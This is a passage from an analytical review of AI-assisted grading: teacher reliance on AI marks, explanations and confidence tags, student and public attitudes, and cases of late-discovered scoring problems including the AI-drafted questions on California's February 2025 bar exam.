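Uma and colleagues tested explanations of the score itself. The 14 primary-school teachers in their study, introduced in the first section, saw step-by-step explanations for some answers and short summaries for others. The step-by-step explanations showed the relevant marking guideline, the rubric and the reason for each mark. The summaries mainly explained why the student had lost marks.

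Each teacher marked 32 mathematics answers in two sets of 16, one set for each kind of explanation, with 15 minutes per set. Teachers could mark each answer on their own or open the AI's mark, which came with an explanation and a tag of high or low confidence, and then accept or change that mark.

| Explanation | Confidence tag | Answers where the teacher used the AI's mark | Wrong marks changed | Right marks changed |
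|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 84% | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step | Low | 48% | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 73% | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 38% | 69% | 36% |

The last two columns cover only the AI marks that teachers chose to open. To summarise them, the researchers used the positive likelihood ratio, a measure from medical testing:

$$LR^+ = \frac{\text{share of wrong marks that the teacher changes}}{\text{share of right marks that the teacher changes}}$$

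The ratio shows how strongly a teacher's change suggests that the AI's mark was wrong. Suppose two teachers each check 100 AI marks, of which 20 are wrong, and any wrong mark they change becomes right:

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks changed (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Right marks changed (of 80) | 1 | 8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.20 / 0.0125 = 16 | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 |
| Wrong marks at the end | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

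Before anyone checks, the odds that a mark is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by teacher A's ratio of 16 gives odds of 4 to 1 that a mark teacher A changed was wrong, as four of the five were. Teacher A's changes are more reliable than teacher B's, but teacher B leaves the class with fewer wrong marks. A teacher can therefore have a high ratio and still rely far too much on the AI's scores.

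Uma and colleagues report a ratio of 11.5 for step-by-step explanations and 4.60 for summaries. If a fifth of the AI's marks were wrong, about 74% of the marks that teachers changed would have needed changing with step-by-step explanations, and 53% with summaries. These ratios are close to what the high-confidence rows alone would give. If teachers had opened equal numbers of right and wrong marks under each tag, the ratios would be only about 6 and 3, still higher for step-by-step explanations.

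Step-by-step explanations mainly kept teachers from changing marks that were already right. If the AI gave 80 right and 20 wrong marks, all tagged high-confidence, the study's percentages imply that a teacher shown step-by-step explanations instead of summaries would change about six fewer right marks and miss one or two more wrong ones. The class would therefore end up with more correct marks overall.

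The difference in mistakes caught could easily be due to chance. Each row of the results covers at most 112 answers. If half the AI marks were wrong, a gap of 7 percentage points would be about four marks across 14 teachers.

The interviews suggest how overreliance can happen. One teacher reasoned that the mark was probably correct because the AI was "using the correct rubric and guideline", but an engine can quote the right rule and misapply it. The teachers also wanted the steps so they would have something to show a parent who appealed. Explanations can be worth having for that purpose even if they don't help anyone catch errors.

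Geniebook, the Singapore company behind the grading system, funded the study and employs two of its three authors. The teachers were also salaried Geniebook staff who participated as part of their normal work. The paper states that the company couldn't veto publication and that the teachers' answers wouldn't affect their jobs. Teachers may still find it awkward to reject their employer's product. This doesn't make the results wrong, but other researchers should repeat the test with teachers from ordinary schools.

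### Written reasons and highlighted words

In *When AI explains in natural language* (2025), Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues had educators grade work and write feedback with no AI support, with an older kind of explanation that highlights the words that most influenced the AI, or with an explanation in ordinary sentences. According to Claire Labs' short summary of the article, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, the written explanations led to significantly better feedback than either alternative. Educators also liked them much more and were more willing to use them, but grading accuracy didn't improve significantly.

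The two outcomes may differ because a written explanation contains sentences that a teacher can adapt for the student, which can improve feedback even if the teacher checks the score no more carefully. Highlighted words offer little to adapt. Written explanations are therefore more useful to a school that mostly wants better comments than to one that wants fewer wrong grades.

A trial of FeedbackWriter, which suggests rubric-based feedback on essays, also found that students benefited. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that 354 students received feedback either from teaching assistants alone or from teaching assistants who could adopt, edit or discard the AI's suggestions. The second group's revised essays were better, by a margin equivalent to moving from about the 50th to the 70th percentile.

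The 11 teaching assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements on the rubric, but this figure doesn't show how well they checked them. They may have caught every error if the AI was right 88% of the time, whereas if it was right 75% of the time, they accepted at least 13 wrong judgements in every 100. The better revisions show that the help was useful on the whole, but not whether the assistants caught the AI's errors.

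### Confidence tags

Uma and colleagues found that the confidence tag affected acceptance much more than the explanation did. Changing the tag from high to low cut the use of AI marks by about 35 percentage points, while replacing the step-by-step explanation with a summary cut it by about 10.

But a low tag barely helped teachers correct errors. Mostly it made them more suspicious of right and wrong marks alike. Among the AI marks they opened, a low tag led them to change 5 percentage points more of the wrong ones, but also 9 to 23 points more of the right ones.

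The test may have understated how useful the confidence tag can be. The researchers chose questions that were balanced for both confidence and accuracy. If they balanced the two fully, a low tag was no more likely than a high one to accompany a wrong mark, so teachers could gain nothing by following it. In normal use the tag should carry some information, so a similar drop in acceptance could help. One teacher asked, "If your AI isn’t 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?" A supplier could answer by reporting how many marks with each tag had turned out to be wrong.

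Commercial tools already use such tags to decide how much a teacher checks. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a system that grades handwritten science and mathematics work and rates its confidence in each grade as high, medium or low. Instructors can choose to review only the grades with lower confidence on an exam, or to rely entirely on the AI for homework. A badly calibrated tag does more damage here than in the Singapore experiment, because nobody reviews the mistakes that were tagged as high confidence.

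### Teacher first or AI first

*Pensieve Grader* also lets instructors hide the AI's grade while they mark an answer. There is good reason to do this, because the Greek teachers saw the 5 before they had formed their own view, and many of their grades stayed close to it.

If a teacher marks answers before seeing the AI's scores, the AI acts as a second marker. Suppose the AI marks 100 one-point answers and gets 20 wrong, the teacher gets 10 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 answers: 18 where the AI is wrong and 8 where the teacher is. The teacher can reread those 26 and has a fair chance of fixing most of the mistakes. Both will give the same wrong mark to only two answers, though in practice there would be more, because teachers and AIs both tend to make mistakes on hard answers. The drawback is that the teacher has to mark all 100 answers, so the AI saves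 no time.

An experiment on decisions outside grading suggests another drawback. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people made a decision alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation of it. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that they would switch to a conflicting prediction by 42%. If someone switches half the time, a person who is one point more confident would switch about 37% of the time. If teachers respond the same way, confident teachers will adopt fewer of the AI's mistakes but also correct fewer of their own.

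The explanations in that experiment didn't make people more accurate than the prediction alone had, and they were no more helpful when the prediction was wrong. They did raise people's average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81. Everyone saw the explanation last, so some of that rise may have come from thinking about the decision for longer.

None of these experiments compared teachers who marked first with teachers who saw the AI's mark first while keeping everything else the same. The case for marking first rests on the arithmetic and on what is known about first impressions. A reasonable compromise would be for teachers to mark only a random sample of answers first, which takes less time than marking them all and gives teachers an idea of how often the AI is wrong before they check the rest.

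### Training

There is even less evidence about training. According to Claire Labs's summary of the study by Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues, educators who had worked with AI explanations did better on later tasks without them. They may have learned what to look for in an answer. The result is encouraging, but it concerns teachers' own grading and doesn't show that they became better at catching an AI's mistakes.

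Uma and colleagues recommend practice sessions in which teachers look for errors planted among correct AI marks, but they didn't test this. All 14 teachers in their study got a short introduction with eight answers and saw the correct marks afterwards, so there is no untrained group for comparison. A school that tries such sessions should include plenty of correct marks. Otherwise, teachers may just learn to change more marks, including correct ones.

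### Which information changed the corrections

| Information | Effect on acceptance or confidence | Effect on correcting errors |
|---|---|---|
| An AI label instead of a colleague's (Goulas and colleagues) | Lower ratings of the grader | Less correction of harsh marks; no clear effect for lenient ones |
| Steps instead of a summary (Uma and colleagues) | About 10 points more AI marks used | Fewer right marks changed; possibly fewer wrong ones too |
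| A low confidence tag instead of a high one (Uma and colleagues) | About 35 points fewer AI marks used | Slightly more wrong marks changed, and many more right ones |
| Written reasons instead of highlights or no AI (Claire Labs) | More satisfaction and willingness to use them | No significant gain in accuracy |
| An explanation after the AI's prediction (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) | More confidence | No gain in accuracy |

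Only the label clearly affected how well teachers corrected errors, and it made them worse at it. Teachers should still be told about the AI's role, because they need to know which scores nobody has checked, but this result is a reason to doubt that telling them is enough. Step-by-step explanations look the most useful because they seem to prevent needless changes, but the evidence comes from 14 people.

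Two larger trials could improve on this. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan to give about 1,500 teachers no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or the same grade with a one-sentence reason and some context about the task and rubric. Some of the AI grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could measure what the first Greek experiment couldn't. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but the registry listed no results that March.

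One weakness of the plan is that the third group receives both the context, including the rubric, and the AI's reason. If that group does best, some or all of the benefit may come from the rubric. Testing this would require a fourth group that has the rubric but no AI.

The second trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work. One third would work without AI, one third with an ordinary chatbot, and one third with an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh advice. The registry listed no results in April 2026, three months before the planned end date. The harsh assistant will test the Greek finding more realistically than a label on a made-up exercise. But the plan has no lenient assistant, so the trial can't show whether teachers are any better at resisting an AI that scores too generously.

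## Surveys and interviews on what students and teachers want to know

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what to tell people. Students and teachers may want to know something else, or may already misunderstand how the scoring works, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them.

### What students believe about the grader

*Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied an American programming course in which software marked students' short explanations of code in homework and exams. The software was much simpler than an LLM. It had learned from earlier students' answers to give positive or negative weights to words and pairs of neighbouring words. The researchers analysed surveys from 49 students and interviewed another 22.

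More than three-quarters of these students thought that the grader looked for keywords. This was close to the truth for this grader, although Orgill and colleagues later listed it among students' false beliefs. Nearly all of the students missed that some words lowered the score. One interviewee wrote long answers to fit in as many keywords as possible, which probably backfired, because longer answers tended to score lower. This was the only clearly harmful strategy in the interviews. Half of the interviewees thought the grader preferred technical terms to everyday words, and four tried to memorise model answers.

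The belief that the grader looks for keywords becomes wrong when the grader changes. The students in Orgill and colleagues' study had used a similar word-based grader all semester before they encountered a GPT-4-based grader. Advice that suited the old grader could mislead them about the new one, so students need to know when a course switches graders.

Hsu and colleagues also asked students to estimate how often the grader made mistakes:

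| | Average guess | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the grader fails | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that it passes | 17% | 15% |
| Failed answers that really are wrong | 55% | 94% |
| Passed answers that really are right | 85% | 76% |

The third row matters most to a student who has just lost a mark. The actual rates imply that about 70 of every 200 answers were right. The grader would fail 7 of those and about 110 of the 130 wrong ones, so only about 6% of failed answers deserved to pass. Students put that share at 45%. The instructor had set the grader to err toward passing answers, but 90% of students believed it erred toward failing them. Students who guessed a higher rate of undeserved fails were also more likely to call the grading unfair.

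Students may overestimate how often they are wrongly failed because they can't easily recognise a grading mistake. *Strategies for deploying unreliable AI graders in high-transparency high-stakes exams* (Azad et al., 2020) found that students who got no credit couldn't reliably tell whether the grader had made a mistake, even with the correct solution in front of them. In the later interviews with planted grading errors, students disagreed with about as many deserved fails as undeserved ones, so about half of the fails a student remembers as unfair may have been deserved.

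Later surveys differ on how much students trust AI graders. In *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024), three groups of students rated their trust in AI graders between −0.51 and −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. The same groups rated two possible uses of such graders between 0.63 and 0.98, so they were willing to use graders they didn't much trust. Orgill and colleagues' students were more positive about accuracy, even without the notice. Students may be getting used to AI, but the difference could also be because explanations of a few lines of code are easier to grade than proofs, or because these students were rating one particular grader rather than AI graders in general.

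### Seven weeks with an LLM grader

Most of these surveys cover brief contact with a grader, but Kara and Yıldırım (2026), in *From black box to pedagogical partner*, followed 47 university students who used an LLM assessment system for seven weeks in an ordinary course. They interviewed 24 of the students in focus groups and analysed 175 written comments, students' ratings of the feedback and the system's logs.

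Students described the system as a learning assistant, an impartial evaluator and a way to assess themselves. They felt free to fail and try again without anyone judging them. Explanations helped them understand the reasons for their scores, and Kara and Yıldırım consider this decisive for trust.

The students used a system that explained its scores and could only guess how they would have felt about one that didn't, so "decisive" is a strong word for what they reported. Students also can't tell from their own scores whether a grader is impartial, because detecting bias requires comparing groups.

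Over the seven weeks, students moved from rapid trial and error to fewer, more deliberate attempts. Kara and Yıldırım take this as a sign that students were absorbing the assessment criteria, but students who had only learned what scores well on this system would behave the same way. A teacher could find out which had happened by marking later work without the system.

### Explanations, control and ethical language

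In *Transparency, Ethical Framing, and User Agency as Determinants of Trust*, Garcia (2026) tested which features of an AI assessment platform students respond to. The experiment varied how transparent the platform was, whether it came with ethical framing, and how much control students had. This produced eight versions, each with about 30 of the 240 undergraduates if the groups were equal.

Transparency influenced trust the most. Control partly made up for a lack of transparency, and ethical framing had little effect once students were using the platform. A page of responsible AI principles is therefore unlikely to satisfy students who want to know how they got their score.

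This result favours transparency more than the earlier experiments with notices and explanations, which found small or null effects. But Garcia measured only opinions and intentions, such as perceived fairness and willingness to adopt the platform. The result also suggests that vendors could gain some trust by adding an appeal button to an opaque system, even if nobody reads the appeals.

### Too much to read

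Teachers may have to read explanations for hundreds of scores, rather than the one a student reads. Keulemans and colleagues revised their essay-scoring prototype after sessions with two groups of experts, then showed it to seven teaching assistants in educational sciences. In the expert sessions, eight specialists in educational technology asked for links to the course material, confidence ratings and figures on past accuracy. Seven specialists in human–computer interaction wanted graphs instead of numerical confidence ratings, and wanted teachers to confirm every score.

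The teaching assistants liked the explanations in principle, but four of the seven worried about the workload. One objected that "you need to read a lot more". Each explanation was short, but there was one for every criterion. At 50 words per explanation, a teacher with 150 essays and six criteria per essay would have 45,000 words to read, which would take about three hours on top of reading the essays.

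Three assistants thought the AI would save time on form, such as language and referencing style. "You can almost blindly accept it," one said. They still preferred to leave form to the AI after the researchers told them its language scores agreed less well with human scores than its content scores did.

This may be sensible if language carries few marks, or if the human language scores are the unreliable ones, since low agreement doesn't show which scores are wrong. But the AI's language scores could still be wrong, and in the tests on English learners' essays, the best model scored grammar much too harshly. The assistants were also describing what they would do with a prototype, and they might be more careful with their own students' grades.

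Two of the assistants saw grading as a core part of their job. One wanted the teacher to score first and the AI second. Five suggested that the prototype should help write feedback for students, which one assistant said they currently don't get.

### Polls on AI marking

Most polls measure whether people approve of AI marking, not what they want to know about it. A 2025 YouGov poll of British adults for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, reported by the education magazine Tes, found the largest number of opponents. An older Tes article covers a YouGov survey for Ofqual. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) polled undergraduates in December 2024.

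| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Ofqual, older | Public, young people, teachers and others | Whether they would be happy for AI to mark exams | 26% happy overall, 36% of young people; six in ten teachers not happy |
| Freeman, 2024 | 1,041 full-time UK undergraduates | "Would you put in more or less effort for AI-assessed exams?" | More 34%, less 29%, no effect 27%, not sure 10% |
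| YouGov for Cambridge, 2025 | 2,221 UK adults | Whether teachers should use AI to mark coursework | 62% against, 27% for |

In the Cambridge poll, 59% of the same adults supported teachers using AI for administration, so the opposition isn't a general dislike of AI in schools. Schools Week adds that 67% of women and 57% of men opposed the use of AI for marking. In the Ofqual survey, people were also more willing to let AI check the accuracy of marking than to let it do the marking.

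Freeman's question is hard to interpret because students might give the same answer for different reasons. They might work harder because an AI seems stricter or because it seems fairer, and they might work less hard because they distrust it or expect to fool it. Students at the research-intensive Russell Group universities were the most likely to say they would work less hard. The next edition, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), polled 1,054 students but has no figure on AI marking, so these surveys can't show whether opinion has shifted.

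Jim Dickinson reports in Wonkhe that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked if academics should be able to use AI in marking. But he gives this answer little weight because such questions don't specify the type of marking or whether a person is involved. The choice experiment described earlier supports him, since students welcomed AI alongside a human marker but not on its own, and a yes-or-no question about "AI marking" doesn't distinguish between the two.

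Polls about AI also need a comparison with the existing system, because people who are unhappy about AI marking may have been unhappy about marking already. In Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026), only about half of respondents agreed that the process for reviewing marks and appealing results is fair.

### Where the requests agree and differ

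| Topic | Students | Teaching assistants in Leuven |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a score | Want to understand the score and how to earn the next one | Want them short |
| Human review | Want a person to check marks that count | See grading as their own duty |
| Error rates | Mostly ask for fewer errors; also favour marking with evidence of reliability | Didn't change their preference after hearing about lower agreement |
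| Control | Want to appeal or try again | Want to change scores, and in one case to score first |
| Data use | Rarely raise it in connection with graders | Didn't raise it |

Respondents agreed most clearly about human involvement in grading. Some students in Orgill and colleagues' study accepted the AI grader for practice but wanted a person to check any mark that counted. Nine of Hsu and colleagues' 22 interviewees preferred manual grading altogether. The Leuven assistants were also more open to AI for practice work than for final grades. Explaining how an AI grades cannot satisfy someone who wants a person to read the essay.

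Students and teachers want explanations of scores for different purposes. Nine of the interviewees asked for lessons on how to write for the grader, covering how it works, with tips and worked examples. Teachers need explanations that let them check a score quickly. One long explanation could frustrate both groups by giving teachers too much to read and students no advice on their next answer.

Students' interest in error rates is mostly indirect. In the interviews, 17 of 22 wanted the grader to be more accurate, which isn't the same as wanting to see its error rate. In *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, students cared about recognition of creativity as well as evidence of reliability. Students can't learn from an ordinary agreement figure whether an unusual but good answer will get the marks it deserves.

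Data use is a prominent topic in law and research ethics but hardly came up in these interviews. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 18% of students were less likely to use AI tools for their studies because of poor data protection, but that finding is about tools students choose for themselves. Students may have more to say about data when a school sends their essays to a company without asking them.

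### What people ask for and what they use

Of Hsu and colleagues' 22 interviewees, 19 had never considered that the grader might mark wrong answers as correct. When the interviewers raised this possibility, 13 thought it unfair that students could get credit they hadn't earned. A notice based only on what students asked for would have left out the error they are worst at catching.

Some interviewees wanted course staff to double-check the grader's mistakes, especially in exams. Staff were already rechecking every exam answer that the grader had failed, but they hadn't announced this. A one-sentence announcement would have been enough to answer the request.

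Telling students how a grader works isn't always enough, though. The instructor had said in a lecture that the grader used natural-language processing and was "pretty good" but not perfect, but only one interviewee mentioned using what the course had told them to work out how it worked. Most relied on their own marks and the model answers. Orgill and colleagues avoided this problem by quizzing students on their notice, so the experiment can't show how many would have read it on an ordinary results page.

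What students request also depends on how researchers ask. When Orgill and colleagues invited any other comments, 97 students responded. Only one asked for more explanation and two wanted someone to verify the grading, while 51 had nothing to add. More than half of the 97 had already read the notice, which may have answered their questions. Even so, students will probably say yes to an interviewer who asks "Would you like an explanation?" far more often than they would request one unprompted.

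The people who volunteer may not be those who most need the information. None of Hsu and colleagues' interviewees reported doing worse than average in the course, and about 80% were women, compared with 46% of the class. Students who are failing or who struggle with the language of the test may have different questions. The Leuven assistants all worked in educational sciences and may think about assessment more than most university teachers do.

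The Leuven sessions show that requested information doesn't always influence decisions. Experts asked for accuracy figures and the researchers added them, but the teaching assistants kept their preference even when the figures favored the alternative. A school that adds such information should therefore record how often teachers open it and whether they then correct more wrong scores. For students, it could count how many open an explanation and how many of their appeals succeed. An explanation that few students open could still be useful, because those students may be the ones with a wrong score.

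## Cases in which AI use or scoring errors came to light late

Students can ask for an explanation or a recheck only if they have reason to suspect a problem. California's bar exam candidates learned eight weeks after taking their test that AI had helped write it. In Massachusetts and Texas, wrong scores were discovered only because teachers or school districts questioned them.

### California: who knew about the AI questions

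The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The NCBE does not allow remote testing with its questions, so in August 2024 the State Bar hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new ones for an exam six months away.

The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports that the State Bar planned to fill part of the exam with questions from its test for first-year law students. In October, staff realised that these questions left out part of the law of torts and six topics that make up half of criminal law and procedure. On 30 October, a manager in the admissions office emailed ACS Ventures, the company that analysed the exam's statistics, to ask it to write the missing questions. ACS had already used ChatGPT to write 14 questions for a trial in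 November.

The final exam had 117 questions from Kaplan, 54 from the first-year test and 29 that ACS had written with AI. Few people knew about the 29:

| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Former admissions director and the office's special counsel | Discussed AI drafting with ACS in May 2024; the director was also copied into the October request |
| Reviewers | Saw the questions without their sources |
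| Executive director, Committee of Bar Examiners and Board of Trustees | Admissions staff did not tell them about the decision |
| California Supreme Court | Approved changes to the exam in October 2024 after reading about Kaplan's questions |
| Test takers | Some suspected AI; the State Bar confirmed it on 21 April 2025 |

Nobody now at the State Bar can identify who decided to ask ACS for questions. On 30 September 2024, the Committee approved "Kaplan-developed multiple-choice questions" in a resolution reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*. Four days later, the State Bar also described only Kaplan's work in its petition to the Supreme Court, although staff had by then asked ACS to write questions for the trial.

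The contracts did not lead to disclosure of the AI use either. Kaplan's had terms about AI, but ACS's had none and did not mention writing questions. *State Bar did not mention AI in contracts for February exam* (Daily Journal, 2025) quotes a statement in which the State Bar conceded that it had been "inappropriate" to use AI without transparency and a policy-level decision.

The California bar exam began on 25 February 2025. The State Bar disclosed the use of AI near the end of a press release about scoring. At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court had not known about it either. The Court demanded an explanation. On 2 May it approved the proposed scoring but said it "remains concerned" about how the State Bar had produced the questions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

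Some test takers had already complained of typing errors, questions with several right answers and AI authorship. They were right that AI had written some of the questions, but typing errors were poor evidence of it. Shortly before the exam, a legal expert found 60 questions that needed small corrections to wording or grammar. AI had written only 29 questions, so at least 31 of the 60 were not written by AI.

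### How the State Bar reviewed the questions

The State Bar of California gave the explanation the Court had demanded in its *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*. ACS gave ChatGPT's drafts a standard structure but did not check them for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers, which was the job of panels of law teachers and practising lawyers. Hiding the source of each question from the panels was sensible because it stopped them from judging AI-drafted questions more harshly or more leniently than others.

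After the panels, a single legal expert edited questions in all seven subjects. The NCBE employs 14 such experts, two for each subject. The State Bar told the Court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam. This was true, but the California State Auditor found that 23 questions reached the expert only in a final check, twelve days before the exam. By then the State Bar had printed the materials and uploaded the questions, so it corrected nothing. Six questions that the expert had marked as possibly wrong in law also went into the exam.

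The State Bar's lists imply that four of those six questions came from Kaplan and two from the first-year test, so none was an AI question. The Daily Journal therefore seems wrong, at least about errors of law, when it says reviewers were more likely to flag the AI questions for "typos or incorrect facts". The AI questions stood out for a different reason, which became clear only after people had answered them.

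The review panels were not good at predicting which questions would fail. The State Bar later excluded 29 of the exam's 200 questions from scoring (by coincidence, the same number as ACS had written). The panels had seen problems in 17 of these and approved the other 12. It is hard to judge the panels even on those 17 without knowing how many good questions they also criticised.

A trial could have caught more of the bad questions, but the State Bar had tried out only 35 of the exam's 200 questions. Those 35 were the best performers among the 49 in the November trial, and they included 11 of the 14 that ACS had written with AI. The other 18 AI questions went into the exam untested.

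### How the AI questions performed

After the exam, ACS flagged any question with poor statistics, such as one that nearly everyone got right or one that did not separate stronger from weaker candidates.

| Source | Questions | Flagged | Left out of scores | Stronger candidates did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, with AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) | 9 (8%) |
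| First-year test | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) | 2 (4%) |

The gap in flagged questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in questions left out of the scores could easily be due to chance, but that column understates the problem. The State Bar dropped all six AI questions because stronger candidates had done worse on them than weaker ones, which is the flaw counted in the last column. It dropped several Kaplan and first-year questions for other reasons, including eight just to reach a planned total.

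On one of the six questions, about criminal law, 34% of candidates chose the official answer and 50% chose a different one. The statistics cannot show whether the official answer was wrong or the question misled people who knew the law well.

It would be a mistake to blame the whole gap on AI, because the AI questions covered different material from the rest. The auditor's appendix allows a comparison within subjects:

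| Subject | AI questions flagged | Other questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| Contracts | 1 of 2 | 3 of 28 |
| Civil procedure, evidence and real property | 0 of 6 | 11 of 78 |
| Constitutional law | None on the exam | 5 of 29 |

The AI questions failed mainly in criminal law and torts, the two subjects where staff had found gaps. The 18 untested AI questions were almost certainly all in these two subjects. ACS had written two questions per subject for the November trial, so the eight AI questions in other subjects must have come from that trial, along with three of the 21 in criminal law and torts.

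The lack of a trial can't fully explain why the AI questions did worse, because most of the human-written questions were untested too. Even if all three trialled AI questions in criminal law and torts were flagged, at least 9 of the 18 untested ones (50%) were flagged as well. At most 19 of Kaplan's 93 untested questions on the exam (about 20%) were flagged.

Several explanations besides AI remain possible. The missing topics may have been harder to write about. Kaplan also has lawyers who write and edit its questions over several rounds, and it revised the questions after the panels commented on them. ACS specialises in statistics, and Katie Moran, a law professor quoted by the Daily Journal, considered ACS's lack of legal expertise a bigger problem than its use of AI. If Kaplan's lawyers had started from the same ChatGPT drafts, the results might have been much better.

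ACS also wrote questions, led the panels that reviewed them and then judged how they had performed, roles that should have been separate. The auditor criticised this for creating an apparent conflict of interest. The figures don't suggest that ACS protected its own work, since its questions look worst in them, and the State Bar gave the Court the statistics for each AI question.

### Which harms came from AI

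Candidates lost no points on the six worst AI questions, but they lost about eleven minutes, based on 200 questions in six hours. The NCBE's version of the exam also includes 25 unscored questions, so some lost time of this kind is normal.

The other 23 AI questions, including seven that ACS had flagged, counted towards the results. The 23 made up 13% of the multiple-choice score, or about 7% of the whole exam. On average they separated strong from weak candidates nearly as well as the other scored questions did, partly because the State Bar had already removed the worst ones. Nobody has published how many candidates would have passed or failed without the AI questions.

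The exam software did far more obvious damage. More than half of respondents to the State Bar's survey reported crashes, and more than two-thirds said copying and pasting did not work. The State Bar had seen similar faults in the November trial. To make up for the disruption, it lowered the pass mark, estimated scores for missing answers and made two further adjustments. Together, these changes raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%. Test takers have since agreed to settle their claims over the technical failures with the company that ran the exam for $1.35 million, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*.

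Non-disclosure kept the Committee and the Court from deciding whether to accept AI questions at all, though it did not make the questions themselves worse. It also left candidates to guess about the origin of a test that could decide their careers. The auditor did not consider AI drafting wrong in itself. In the same month that staff asked ACS for the missing questions, the Supreme Court recommended that the State Bar look into technologies such as AI for the exam.

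### Massachusetts: a score that a teacher could check

In 2025 Massachusetts gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays on its state tests. A teacher noticed that some scores did not fit the writing. Rescoring raised one essay from 0 to 6 points out of 7.

The teacher could see the error because the pupils' essays were available next to their scores. A single total for the whole test would have hidden it, because a low total could come from any part. Teachers also know roughly how well their pupils write, so they would notice a 0 for a competent essay at once, even if they knew nothing about the scoring engine.

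A smaller error would have been much harder to spot. If the engine had given the same essay a 5, the teacher would probably have blamed strict marking. Score compression usually produces errors of that size, so teachers who read their pupils' results will catch breakdowns more reliably than everyday inaccuracy.

The errors would hardly have changed the agreement figures. Even if all 1,400 essays had scored six points too low, the state average would have dropped by only about 0.01 points. If the errors were spread evenly, only about one in every 22 classes of 25 students would have had one, so most teachers who checked would have found nothing wrong.

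A random human check of a tenth of the essays, like the one in Texas, would include about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays. That is enough to reveal the fault, but only if someone examines the largest scoring disagreements individually, because 140 errors would barely change an average over 75,000 checked essays.

It isn't clear whether the engine was an LLM. The state's education department has described an engine that works from essays people have scored at each level. This could mean a model trained on those essays, as in Texas, or an LLM with example essays in its prompt. A 0 for an essay worth 6 looks more like a processing fault than a poor judgement of the writing, and either type of engine could be affected by such a fault.

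### Dallas: why 44% is not an error rate

The Longview News-Journal reported that the Dallas school district asked Texas in 2024 to rescore about 4,600 state tests, and that about 44% received higher scores. The Texas scoring engine was not an LLM as defined here, because it produced scores, not text.

It is tempting to conclude that the engine gets 44% of tests wrong. But the district chose which tests to send, and it had every reason to pick those whose scores looked too low. In this invented district, the tests sent for rescoring give the same result as in Dallas:

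| | Tests | Score would rise on rescoring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for rescoring | 4,600 | 2,024 | 44% |
| Not sent | 45,400 | 976 | 2% |
| All | 50,000 | 3,000 | 6% |

The 6% covers only the rescored tests, so the true share for all tests in Dallas could be higher or lower.

A higher score on a second reading does not always mean that the engine was wrong. Human scorers had decided the scores for about a quarter of the written answers in Texas that spring, so some of the original scores came from people. A second reader can also be more generous about a borderline answer. The 44% leaves out scores that were too high, which a district has little reason to challenge.

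The result still matters to the pupils whose scores rose. It also suggests that the district was good at finding doubtful scores, since a random selection would probably have led to far fewer increases. The random tenth of answers that Texas already sends to human scorers is a much better source for estimating the engine's error rate.

### How the fee affects contestability

Dallas had to pay $50 for each test whose score did not rise on rescoring. If 44% of its 4,600 scores rose, it owed about $129,000 for the other 2,576 tests, or $64 per raised score. If the invented district had sent 4,600 tests at random, only 276 scores would have risen, and it would have paid about $216,000, or $783 per raised score.

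A fee like this discourages careless requests, and districts pay nothing when a challenge succeeds. But it also steers them towards the most obvious errors. A district is more likely to lose the fee if it challenges a score that is one point too low, where the case is fair but uncertain, than if it challenges an inexplicable zero. Small errors that affect a whole group of pupils are especially likely to go unchallenged, because no single error seems worth risking $50.

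Because parents had to go through the district, a pupil's chance of a review also depended on the district's budget and whether its staff had time to read the answers. Texas could reduce this disparity by telling districts which scores no person had checked, and by rescoring a small random sample from each district for free.

### A university complaint without proof

University students often have less evidence than the school districts did. The MBA student described earlier had only the result from an AI-detection tool to support a July 2025 complaint about dissertation feedback. Nobody established that the marker had used AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) preferred the marker's account, and the complaint failed.

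The OIA had good reason to be cautious about the tool, because a detector that sounds fairly accurate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 pieces of feedback, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the other 900. A third of its 135 accusations would be false.

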